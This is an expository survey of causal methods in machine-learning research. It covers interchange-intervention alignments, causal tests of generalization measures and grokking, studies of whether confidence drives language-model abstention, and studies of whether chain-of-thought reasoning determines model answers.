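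Sutter and colleagues fitted nonlinear maps to Pythia language models on a task involving names, to test whether the models used an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. The maps reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 percent even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. A 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

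The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In one test on the task with two pairs, a nonlinear map stayed at about 50 percent. But the perfect scores above came from inputs held out from training, so testing on new inputs isn't enough. Restricting the search to linear maps makes success more informative, but it assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly. It also seems sensible to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights, as with probes, and to count only the improvement over that baseline.

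### Outcomes and permitted conclusions

In this table, "no effect" means that the data rule out effects large enough to matter.

| Outcome | Permitted conclusion | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads M, but nobody has intervened | The activations contain information about M | M is a cause or a by-product |
| Ablating M has no effect | The output doesn't need this direction on these prompts | A backup takes over, or the network uses M along another direction |
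| Patching M has no effect in clean or corrupted runs, and ablating M has none even after removing likely backups | M is probably epiphenomenal for this output on these prompts | M affects other outputs or matters on other prompts |
| Ablating M changes the output, but so do control ablations of the same size | The network is sensitive to disturbance in this layer | M has no specific role |
| Ablating M changes the output far more than the controls do, and other tasks are unaffected | The output depends on something in M | M carries something other than its label, such as the form of the question |
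| Patching M gives the source prompt's answer | M can carry the difference between the two prompts to the output | Other routes carry it too, or the patched state never arises naturally |
| Patching M has different effects in clean and corrupted runs | M's effect depends on the rest of the network | M works with other components, or they back it up |
| Steering along M changes the output | M can influence the output | M's natural variation is too small to matter |
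| A linear alignment scores well on new inputs, and far better than on a random network | The network behaves as if it uses the hypothesized variable | Another algorithm fits equally well |
| An unrestricted nonlinear alignment scores well | None about the algorithm | The map does the computation |

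## Which properties of a trained network explain its generalization

Large neural networks have enough parameters to memorize their training data, yet they often do well on new data. Researchers measure this with the *generalization gap*, a network's error rate on new examples minus its error rate on the training examples. Many properties of trained networks correlate with the gap. One is *sharpness*, which is high if small changes to the weights greatly increase the training error.

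Sharpness might control the generalization gap, or the hyperparameters might affect sharpness and the gap separately. For example, training on smaller batches of examples might make networks less sharp and independently shrink the gap. If A is the hyperparameters, M the measured property (here, sharpness) and Y the gap, the first possibility is the causal model and the second is the independent model.

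### Scoring the link between a measure and the gap

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained 2,187 networks to classify small photographs. They used every combination of three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, optimizer, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (the share of neurons that training switches off at random). They aimed to stop every network at the same training loss, so that a generalization measure couldn't succeed just by reflecting how closely each network fitted its training data. With repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks in all and compared over 40 measures.

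Ordinary correlation was a poor guide to which properties explain generalization, since a measure that recorded only a network's depth, and ranked networks of equal depth at random, would have had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the generalization gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore adapted Verma and Pearl's Inductive Causation algorithm (1991), which, like the PC algorithm, removes the link between two variables if they are independent conditional on some set of the other variables.

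The adapted test compares networks in pairs. Let V_M be +1 if the first network has the larger M and −1 otherwise, and define V_Y in the same way for the gap. For a set S of hyperparameters, the score is

score(M) = min over all S with at most two members of I(V_M; V_Y | S) / H(V_Y | S).

The numerator is the conditional mutual information. The denominator is the entropy of V_Y given the hyperparameters in S, which measures the remaining uncertainty about which network has the larger gap. The numerator can't exceed the denominator, so the ratio runs from 0 to 1. Because the test takes the minimum, M must remain informative whichever one or two hyperparameters the test accounts for.

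| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap | No hyperparameters in S | Lowest with one | Lowest with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral measure | −0.58 | 0.254 | 0.098 | 0.056 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.174 | 0.115 | 0.054 |
| Size of the weights | 0.07 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| True gap plus noise | 0.71 | 0.413 | 0.299 | 0.164 |

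Jiang and colleagues considered sharpness the most promising measure. The spectral measure, which is based on how much each layer can stretch its input, scored slightly higher in their full results. In theory, a high spectral measure should go with a large generalization gap, but in these networks it went with a small one. Mutual information ignores whether a relationship is positive or negative, so a measure can score well while contradicting the theory behind it.

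The number of parameters scored zero because depth and width determine it completely. The VC dimension, a classical measure of a model's capacity, also scored zero.

The last row is a benchmark: the generalization gap itself, with random errors of about 2 percentage points added. Even its score fell from 0.413 to 0.164, because the gap varies less once two hyperparameters are accounted for, so the same errors obscure more of the variation. With errors of 5 points, the benchmark scored 0.050, close to the score for sharpness. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a measure has no effect.

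### Too few hyperparameters or too many

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) objects that conditioning on two hyperparameters may not be enough. If more than two affect both M and the gap, the others can still make M and the gap correlate. But conditioning on all the hyperparameters drives the conditional mutual information to zero, even if M is a true cause of the gap.

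A small example shows both problems. Mouton (2024) explains the score in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* using eight networks, one for each combination of two learning rates, two batch sizes and two optimizers. Suppose one value of each hyperparameter adds one point to the gap and separately adds one unit to M, and M has no effect on the gap. If we fix the learning rate and batch size, two networks remain in each group, and the one with the higher M always has the larger gap. The same happens for any other pair of hyperparameters, so M gets a perfect score of 1. Mouton interprets such a score as a strong possibility of a causal relationship, but in this example M does not affect the gap. Fixing the optimizer as well would remove the confounding but leave only one network in each group, with nothing to compare it to.

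Dziugaite and colleagues proposed a different standard, which isn't meant to identify causes. They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of hyperparameters, using ten random seeds for each. For settings that differed in a single hyperparameter, they checked whether each of 24 measures predicted which setting would have the larger generalization gap. Every measure was wrong for all the seeds in at least one comparison. Averages hide such failures, and a theory meant to explain generalization across these settings should not have them.

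### Varying only the random seed

Training several networks with the same hyperparameters but different seeds avoids the collapse to zero, because M and the gap still vary.

*On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind. The *fractal dimension* describes how thoroughly a network's weights fill the space around them as training continues. Tan and colleagues trained each network until it converged, then recorded its weights as points over 5,000 more steps. If the shortest tree connecting n of these points has a total length that grows as n^m, the estimated dimension is 1 / (1 − m). This gives a dimension of 1 for points along a line (m = 0) and 2 for points that fill a flat surface (m = ½). Earlier theoretical work had linked a higher dimension to a larger generalization gap.

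Among seven-layer networks that classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), one version of the dimension had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the gap. But the learning rate divided by the batch size had a correlation of −0.98, so these two hyperparameters alone predicted the gap even better than the dimension did.

Tan and colleagues used 60 networks for each batch size, one for each combination of six learning rates and ten seeds. They calculated the conditional mutual information between dimension and gap given the learning rate, then shuffled values among networks with identical hyperparameters to see what chance would produce. The table gives the p-values for networks that predict Californian house prices or classify digits. The "weights" version of the dimension uses distances between weights, and the "loss" version uses differences in the training loss.

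| Task, layers and version | Smallest batch | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Largest batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, 5, weights | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Housing, 5, loss | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Housing, 7, weights | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Housing, 7, loss | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Digits, 5, weights | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
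| Digits, 5, loss | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Digits, 7, weights | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Digits, 7, loss | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.38 |

For digits, 20 of the 24 tests found no significant dependence, which fits the independent model. But with 60 networks, the correlation within settings would have to be about 0.37 for even an ordinary correlation test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The study's partial correlations also conflict with some of these results. For seven-layer networks and the third batch size, the partial correlation between the loss version and the gap, given the learning rate, was 0.69 and highly significant, while the shuffling test gave a p-value of 0.30. The shuffling test may have missed a real link, or the partial correlation may reflect a curved effect of the learning rate.

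For housing, only 4 of the 24 p-values exceeded 0.05, so the dimension does carry extra information about the gap. But it's doubtful that this supports the theory, because 7 of the 12 partial correlations for the loss version were significantly negative and only 1 was significantly positive. At a given batch size and learning rate, a higher dimension usually went with a smaller gap, even though the overall correlation was positive.

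Tan and colleagues also trained networks on random labels before training them on the correct ones, which produced larger generalization gaps. The theory predicts that these networks should have a higher dimension than normally trained ones. This was true for one of the network designs they tried, but in two others the dimension was lower.

Varying the seed doesn't rule out all confounding, because something else that differs between seeds, such as which features the network learned, might affect both M and the gap. The differences between seeds may also be too small to measure well. Even when Dziugaite and colleagues compared networks of different widths, the gap difference clearly exceeded the noise in only 328 of 4,000 comparisons.

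### Changing the property itself

Intervening on M removes the confounding, but the timing of the intervention matters. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier. Doubling all its weights after training doubles their overall size, or *norm*, without changing any prediction, so it has no effect on generalization. The norm can still help predict the error rate, because the training method they consider chooses the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin.

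Researchers can also intervene during training, for example by adding a penalty on M to the training loss. Jiang and colleagues cautioned that the penalty might make training harder for unrelated reasons, and that training may already favour low values of M, so a penalty would change little even if M matters.

Many recent interventions concern *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early but generalizes only much later. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97, where sums wrap around to 0 on reaching 97. The networks fitted the training data after about 500 steps but took 14,360 on average to generalize. The proposed driver is a fall in *spectral entropy*, which measures how evenly the activations vary across directions. If p_k is the share of the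 variance along the k-th of d principal directions, the entropy is

−Σ p_k ln p_k / ln d.

The entropy is 1 if the variance is equal in all directions and 0 if all of it lies along a single direction. In all ten runs, the entropy fell markedly before the network generalized, on average 1,020 steps earlier.

To prevent this fall in entropy, Truong and colleagues mixed each example's activations with 10 percent of another's throughout training. This delayed generalization by about 5,000 steps (p = 0.044), or about 8,300 steps (p = 0.00005) when they also kept the weight norm on its normal course. But the mixing doesn't act directly on the entropy. If the paired examples are unrelated, it multiplies the variance in every direction by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the shares p_k stay the same. The mixing can keep the entropy high only by changing what the network learns, and that change might delay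 generalization in some other way. The entropy also fell in simpler networks that never generalized, so the fall isn't sufficient for generalization. Truong and colleagues don't make a full causal claim.

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, used better controls on the same kind of task. An extra term in the training loss pulled together the network's internal representations of examples in the same group. Howe changed only how the examples were grouped, and gave each run 50,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to generalize:

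| Training | Runs that generalized |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 |
| Groups with the same a + b, the correct answer | 22 of 30 |
| Groups with the same a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |
| Ordinary, but with the weight norms from the a + b runs | 0 of 15 |

Grouping by a − b is wrong for addition, but it requires the same periodic features of a and b that addition does. A network can only memorize random groups. Because the extra term had the same form in each case, the contrast is good evidence that generalization depends on which features the network forms.

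Howe also concludes that the delay is the time these features take to form, but the evidence is more mixed. With the strongest a + b term, six of ten runs generalized sooner than ordinary training from the same seed, one of them 2.75 times as fast, but two did not generalize within the limit.

The a + b term also doubled or tripled the weight norm. Ordinary training with those norms never succeeded, so the larger norm can't explain the faster runs. Holding the norm low, without any grouping, made generalization a median of 8.6 times as fast, so the norm still matters to grokking. Truong and colleagues' control shows only that a change in the norm doesn't explain the delay from mixing.

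Other signs of grokking may be by-products. In the experiments of *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), uncertainty about a network's parameters dropped suddenly as the network began to generalize. In a simplified mathematical model from the same paper, one mechanism produces both the peaks in uncertainty and the delay in generalization. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which increasing the curvature of the loss had no effect, while suppressing updates outside a learned subspace prevented grokking. But suppressing those updates also limits which solutions training can reach, so it might prevent generalization whatever role curvature plays.

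Flatness, the opposite of sharpness, has perhaps the best support of any general-purpose measure. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and Petzka, 2025) compares it with *neural collapse*, in which a network's representations of each class gather into tight, symmetrical clusters. Both appear around the time a network starts to generalize. Networks generalized equally well whether training encouraged or prevented neural collapse, but they generalized later when steered away from flat solutions. Han and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, neural collapse leads to flatness, which would explain why the two occur together.

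They call flatness only "potentially necessary", and that caution seems right. Each flatness measure that Dziugaite and colleagues tested failed completely in some settings, and a penalty against flat solutions might slow learning for reasons other than reduced flatness. A penalty that disturbs training equally but does not change flatness would help distinguish these explanations, much as Howe's random groups did for features.

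## Does confidence drive a language model's decision to abstain?

Unlike flatness, which is a property of a whole network, confidence varies from question to question, so researchers can study its effects using one trained model and many prompts. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) examines whether confidence determines when a language model declines to answer. It applies AIC comparisons, nested regressions, probes, steering and mediation analysis to this single question, showing how the methods work together.

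### The four phases

The researchers took 1,000 short factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset and gave each question one correct option and three wrong ones. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, without asking the models to write out their reasoning. They dropped a fifth model, Llama 70B, because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions.

1. In Phase 1, the model chose among the four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and rescaled it, using 1,000 other questions, so that it roughly matched the model's accuracy. They call this *calibrated confidence*.
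2. In Phase 2, they added a fifth option, to abstain, and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.
3. In Phase 3, they steered Gemma's activations on 500 of the questions.
4. In Phase 4, they told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold.

GPT-4o got 63.7 percent of the questions right in Phase 1. In Phase 2 it abstained on 56.6 percent and got 69.1 percent of the rest right.

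Confidence is measured in Phase 1 so that the option to abstain can't influence the measurement. But the two phases are separate runs, and the model has no record of Phase 1 during Phase 2, so changing the Phase 1 probability couldn't change the Phase 2 decision. The measured confidence is therefore epiphenomenal by design, and the causal question is whether some internal state that both runs compute drives the decision to abstain.

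### Ranking the predictors

Kumaran and colleagues compared confidence with three other predictors of abstention. *Difficulty* is GPT-4o's accuracy on the question over 20 runs with the options shuffled. The *retrieval score* measures how closely the question matches text found on Wikipedia. The *sentence embeddings* are ten numbers that summarize the question's wording. For GPT-4o, the AIC values were:

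| Predictors | Phase 2 | Phase 4 (all include the threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| No others | 1370.8 | 12874.3 |
| Sentence embeddings | 1368.2 | 12778.1 |
| Retrieval score | 1365.6 | 12765.8 |
| Difficulty | 1346.6 | 12360.7 |
| Confidence | 1227.4 | 10921.0 |
| All four | 1206.4 | 10800.4 |

The first Phase 2 value can be calculated from the abstention rate alone. Confidence is clearly the best single predictor, and adding it to a regression on any one of the other predictors lowers the Phase 2 AIC by more than 119.

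The order of the other three is less informative. Embeddings improve 2 ln L by 22.6, compared with 7.2 for the retrieval score, but rank last because AIC penalizes their ten coefficients. The retrieval score is also crude, because the search failed for 320 questions and the researchers scored these as zero.

The size of confidence's lead over the other three predictors depends on how confidence is measured. Adding calibrated confidence to regressions that already included those three raised the pseudo-R² (the proportional improvement in log-likelihood over a model with no predictors) from 0.044 to 0.153. Adding the uncalibrated probability of the same answer instead raised it only to 0.063.

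These scores are comparable because they all concern the same decisions, but they rank predictors, not causal graphs. A graph in which difficulty affects abstention only through confidence implies, more specifically, that difficulty adds no predictive information once confidence is known. For GPT-4o, a test of this implication gave p = 0.053. That is weak support for independence, because a coefficient with this p-value improves 2 ln L by about 3.7, which is enough to retain it under AIC. The p-values were 0.86 for Qwen and 0.10 for DeepSeek. For Gemma, the only model the researchers steered, difficulty remained clearly significant (p = 0.0004).

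Confidence doesn't fully screen off the question's wording from the decision to abstain. Adding the other three predictors to confidence lowers GPT-4o's AIC by a further 21 points, mostly because of the embeddings.

A perfect screening-off result wouldn't have settled whether confidence drives abstention either. How much GPT-4o knows about a topic might affect its confidence and its abstention separately. Difficulty, measured by GPT-4o's own accuracy, would then be another measure of the same knowledge, and could add nothing to a prediction of abstention from confidence because confidence measures that knowledge better.

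### Instructed thresholds

In Phase 4, the prompt told the model to answer only if it was more than T percent confident, with T ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. For GPT-4o, adding confidence to a regression that already included the threshold lowered the AIC by 1,953. Adding difficulty instead of confidence lowered it by 514, but adding difficulty after confidence lowered it by only 3.

These differences are overstated because the regression treats the decisions as independent, although each question appears 11 times. If the repeats added no information, the improvement in 2 ln L from confidence would be about 178 instead of 1,955, which is still decisive. The improvement from adding every other predictor to a model that already includes confidence would shrink from 143 to 13, which is no more than chance would produce with so many coefficients.

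Since the researchers set T, its effect on abstention is causal. It's less clear that the models compare their confidence C with it. The fitted equation has the form

log-odds of abstaining = constant + bT − cC.

This equation would fit a model that directly compares its confidence with the stated threshold. It would also fit a model that becomes generally more cautious when the threshold is higher, while something related to confidence affects the decision separately. In a direct comparison, one extra point of confidence should offset one extra point of threshold. It offset 1.05 points in DeepSeek, but 1.80 in GPT-4o, 1.49 in Qwen and 0.66 in Gemma. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80 percent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated threshold of only 46 percent.

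Gemma also mostly did not follow the original instruction. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain every time at a 100 percent threshold. The Phase 4 results for Gemma therefore show what it can do with a suitable prompt, not how it usually behaves.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer instead of stating a threshold, and found that several frontier models did not adjust their abstention strategically. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores 0, the best policy is to answer when confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 9 points, the threshold is 90 percent. The two results are compatible, because a model might follow a stated threshold but fail to work one out from the penalty.

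### Verbal confidence

After Phase 1, the researchers also showed each model its own answer and asked how likely it was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". If calibrated confidence captured everything about the model's confidence that affects abstention, adding this *verbal confidence* would not improve predictions of when the model abstains.

The next table shows how well each measure predicts correctness and abstention. For correctness it gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. For Phase 2 abstention it gives the pseudo-R² in regressions that also include the other three predictors.

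| Model | Correctness: calibrated | Correctness: verbal | Abstention: calibrated | Abstention: verbal | Fall in AIC from adding verbal to calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.746 | 0.546 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 82 |
| Gemma | 0.631 | 0.533 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 0.681 | 0.559 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 38 |
| Qwen | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 46 |

Adding verbal confidence to calibrated confidence improves the prediction of abstention in every model, so calibrated confidence does not screen off verbal confidence. Verbal confidence does not screen off calibrated confidence either, since adding calibrated confidence to verbal confidence lowers AIC by 35 to 90 points.

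Kumaran and colleagues infer that verbal and calibrated confidence are both partial readings of a richer internal state. The fact that each helps predict abstention independently of the other doesn't establish this by itself, because two noisy readings of a single quantity would do the same. But noise should weaken a reading's links to correctness and to abstention in roughly the same proportion. In GPT-4o, verbal confidence is far worse than calibrated confidence at predicting correctness, yet almost as good at predicting abstention. This is hard to explain as two readings of the same quantity with different amounts of noise, unless calibrated confidence has some other link to correctness.

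Kumaran (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Using four models and two sets of questions, Kumaran subtracted from verbal confidence the part that calibrated confidence predicts. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than guessing, with a median of 0.49. Kumaran interprets verbal confidence as a sign of how ready the model is to commit to its answer.

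The original study also looked for the richer state inside Gemma. Probes on the activations at the last token before the Phase 1 answer explained 58 percent of the variance in calibrated confidence and 39 percent in verbal confidence. Given the activations, neither measure helped much to predict the other. This is unsurprising for calibrated confidence, because the later layers compute the answer's probability largely from these activations.

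The activations still predicted Phase 2 abstention after the researchers accounted for both confidence measures (AUROC 0.77), and after they also accounted for difficulty, wording and retrieval (0.75). So even before the prompt offers abstention as an option, Gemma's activations contain a lot of information about whether it will abstain that neither confidence measure captures. Kumaran and colleagues leave open what this information is. It might be another aspect of confidence, or something else about the question and its options.

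Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied where a model's verbal report of its confidence comes from. Steering, patching and related experiments on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B suggested that the models form a representation of confidence around the time they answer and retrieve it when asked how confident they are. This doesn't show that the same representation controls abstention.

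### Steering Gemma

To build a steering vector, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma's activations at the last token of the Phase 2 prompt. For each question that Gemma answered correctly, they calculated the margin

m = probability of the best real option − probability of abstaining.

The researchers took 25 high-margin and 25 low-margin questions, balanced across the four answer positions, and subtracted the average activations for the low-margin questions from those for the high-margin ones. Adding this vector was meant to raise confidence, and subtracting it to lower confidence.

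Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 percent of the 500 test questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the rate was 66.5 percent with the strongest low-confidence steering and 7.0 percent with the strongest high-confidence steering. This is good evidence that something along the steering vector affects abstention, but it might not be confidence.

With low-confidence steering, Gemma answered only a third of the questions and got 59.2 percent of those right. With high-confidence steering, it answered 93 percent and got 53.7 percent of those right. If Gemma had answered the third of questions on which its Phase 1 confidence was highest, it should have got roughly 67 percent right, assuming normally distributed scores. So steering doesn't seem to make Gemma abstain first on the questions it is least confident about, although it might also have disrupted the answers themselves.

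The researchers then divided the effect of steering between two mediators. The first is the change in the margin m, which they interpret as a shift in confidence. The second is a change in the decision rule, meaning how likely the model is to abstain at a given level of confidence. They attribute 67.1 percent of the total effect to confidence and 26.2 percent to the decision rule. The remaining direct effect is also substantial, at −0.32, or 39 percent of the total effect of −0.82. The three shares add up to more than 100 percent because effects in a logistic regression don't necessarily sum to the total.

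### Is the mediation result circular?

Gemma outputs whichever option has the highest probability, so it abstains exactly when m is negative. The first mediator is the steered margin minus the unsteered one. The model therefore abstains when

change in m < −(unsteered m).

The mediator and the starting margin together determine the outcome by arithmetic, so any intervention that made Gemma abstain more would count as working through this mediator, whatever it did inside the network.

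For example, suppose an intervention only doubles the weight of the abstention option and leaves the relative weights of the four real options unchanged. Starting from the average probabilities in the study, it would have these effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the best real option | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Probability of abstaining | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Margin m | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| Best option's share among the four real options | 0.49 | 0.49 |
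| Output | Answer | Abstain |

The model is no less sure which answer is best, but the analysis would record a loss of confidence. The probability of the best real option falls only because the probabilities of all five options must add up to 1. For the same reason, the strong negative correlation (−0.89) the researchers found between changes in this probability and changes in the probability of abstaining is weak evidence that steering acts on confidence.

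A related problem is that the steering vector may represent a tendency to abstain rather than confidence, since it separates questions on which Gemma was close to abstaining from questions on which it wasn't. Kumaran and colleagues built it from Phase 2 because they wanted the confidence signals that are active during the decision. That was reasonable for producing a strong effect, but it makes it hard to tell whether the effect comes from confidence or from a tendency to abstain.

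The paper's controls address other concerns. Testing on new questions guards against a vector that works only for the questions used to build it, and balancing the answer positions guards against one that favours a particular option. Comparing each question with itself removes stable differences between questions. Adding difficulty to the mediation analysis left the share attributed to confidence at about 71 percent, but an intervention that merely favoured abstention would pass this check too. The study didn't steer with random directions or with vectors from Phase 1.

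Two other analyses in the paper point to a better mediator. In Phase 4, the researchers found that confidence measured with the abstention option present already reflects the decision, and they call it "post-decisional". The Phase 3 mediator uses the same kind of confidence. When they compared Phases 1 and 2, they rescaled the probabilities of the four real options to add up to 1. Using that rescaled confidence as the mediator would show whether steering makes the model less sure of its answer.

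The follow-up removes one part of the circularity because it doesn't use abstention to build the steering vectors. Kumaran built the vectors for Gemma 4 31B by comparing high- and low-confidence answers at the token right after the Phase 1 answer. One vector came from verbal confidence and the other from calibrated confidence, and Kumaran removed from each the component along the other. Steering towards low verbal confidence still increased abstention on 200 new questions. Steering towards high verbal confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. Steering with the calibrated confidence vector also changed the abstention rate.

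This is better evidence that something related to confidence affects the decision, though steering with a random vector of the same size would be a useful comparison. The vectors could still carry a readiness to commit. At the same token, a probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with only 0.66. Kumaran claims that verbal confidence and abstention share an internal state, not that the reported confidence causes the decision.

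### Which causal graphs survive

| Graph | Relevant evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The question affects abstention through a single confidence state, which calibrated confidence measures exactly | Verbal confidence, wording and activations all add information | Rejected |
| The same, but calibrated and verbal confidence are both noisy readings of that state | Verbal confidence predicts abstention about as well as calibrated confidence but correctness much worse | Doubtful |
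| The question affects abstention only through several confidence signals | Fits if the unexplained information in the activations is also about confidence | Survives |
| The question affects abstention through confidence and by other routes | Fits the extra contributions of wording in GPT-4o and difficulty in Gemma 3 | Survives |
| The question separately affects confidence and a readiness to commit, and only the readiness affects abstention | Fits the original steering; harder to reconcile with the steering of Gemma 4 | Survives, with less support |

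The fourth graph seems the most plausible because it needs no special explanation for the leftover effects of the question. But the original study's strongest model comparisons come from GPT-4o, while all of its steering was done on Gemma, so no single language model provides all the evidence.

Researchers could test the last graph by steering with a vector built in Phase 1 and measuring confidence among the four real options only. If abstention rose while that confidence stayed the same, the vector would be changing the model's readiness to commit or its decision rule. If confidence fell on some questions and abstention rose only on those, the case that confidence causes abstention would be much stronger.

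## Do written reasoning and self-explanations drive or report the answer?

Language models often write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The answer might depend on this reasoning, or it might already be determined before the model writes text that supports it. An explanation written after the answer can't affect it, so the question is whether the explanation depends on what produced the answer.

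### Four graphs for written reasoning

Bao, Zhang and colleagues, in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, connect each of their four graphs for the instruction, the reasoning and the answer with a kind of behaviour:

| Graph | What the answer depends on | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | The reasoning only | The model reasons its way to the answer |
| Common cause | The instruction only | The reasoning explains an answer reached some other way |
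| Full | Both | A mixture |
| Isolation | Neither | The model recalls the answer from the question, or guesses |

They hold the question fixed, so "instruction" means the rest of the prompt, such as the task description and its wording. The question can affect the answer directly in all four graphs.

To test the link from reasoning to answer, they kept the instruction and replaced the reasoning with either a correct solution or a corrupted copy of the model's own. They corrupted mathematical reasoning by changing the numbers at random, and logical reasoning by negating the last third of the statements. To test the link from instruction to answer, they kept the reasoning and either paraphrased the instruction or added a suggestion that a wrong answer was correct.

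A link counted as real if accuracy changed significantly in McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose answers switch between right and wrong. If b answers switch from right to wrong and c switch from wrong to right, the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). With 30 switches one way and 10 the other, the statistic is 10. By chance, it would exceed 6.6 only 1 percent of the time. The test can't detect a change from one wrong answer to another.

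The table gives the accuracy of GPT-3.5 in percent:

| Task | Unaltered | Correct reasoning | Corrupted reasoning | Wrong suggestion | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 78.2 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 22.8 | Common cause |
| Multiplication | 45.4 | 63.8 | 0.0 | 41.2 | Full |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 74.2 | 100.0 | 1.8 | 74.6 | Chain |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 52.0 | 77.7 | 42.7 | 50.3 | Full |
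| FOLIO (logic) | 58.8 | – | 49.5 | 56.3 | Chain |
| LogiQA (logic) | 48.0 | – | 44.0 | 43.3 | Full |

The first and third rows differ sharply. When GPT-3.5 added numbers, its answers did not depend on its written working. When the working was wrong, the answer was still correct more than 60 percent of the time. On word problems, its answers depended almost entirely on the reasoning.

The verdicts for logic are less certain. The wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on FOLIO and 1.7 on ProofWriter, but only the ProofWriter effect was significant, because ProofWriter had 600 questions and FOLIO had 204. The "chain" verdict for FOLIO therefore rests on a null result from a small sample.

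Bao and colleagues tested four models from 2023 on six tasks. They found the full graph in 10 of the 24 cases, common cause in 5, isolation in 5 and the chain in 4.

### Models trained to reason

Newer reasoning models write a long exploratory "thinking" section, then a tidier explanation, then the answer. Fu, Bao and colleagues, in *Correlation or Causation*, altered each part separately and measured the fall in accuracy as a share of the largest fall possible. On three-digit multiplication, DeepSeek-R1 normally got 99.0 percent right, compared with 98.8 percent with randomized thinking, 98.2 percent with a wrong suggestion and 65.2 percent with a randomized explanation. Only the last fall, an effect of 34 percent, was significant, so they classified this case as a chain.

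The chain fitted 19 of 30 cases for reasoning models (63 percent) and 9 of 30 for ordinary ones (30 percent). It fitted five of six tasks each for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose developers used reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. For each of three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output, it fitted three of six tasks, no better than for the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

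To study the training itself, Fu and colleagues applied this kind of reinforcement learning to a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The number of chains rose from one to four out of six, but the average effect of the reasoning on the answer fell slightly, from 61.2 to 58.7 percent of the maximum. The extra chains appeared because wrong suggestions no longer had a significant effect on three tasks. The training seems to have made the model harder to mislead on those tasks without making it rely more on its written reasoning.

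The effect behind a "chain" verdict can also be weak. When the researchers randomized DeepSeek-R1's explanation, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics questions, fell from 96.2 percent to 85.8 percent. The model may have taken the answer from its thinking section, which was still intact. When the researchers randomized the thinking, they left the explanation intact, so each could have served as a backup for the other. Randomizing both together would better test whether the model needs its written reasoning.

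The classification isn't very stable either. Four models appear in both papers, and 7 of their 24 classifications differ. GPT-4 on GSM8K, for example, changed from a chain to isolation. The follow-up used fewer kinds of intervention, which may account for some of the changes.

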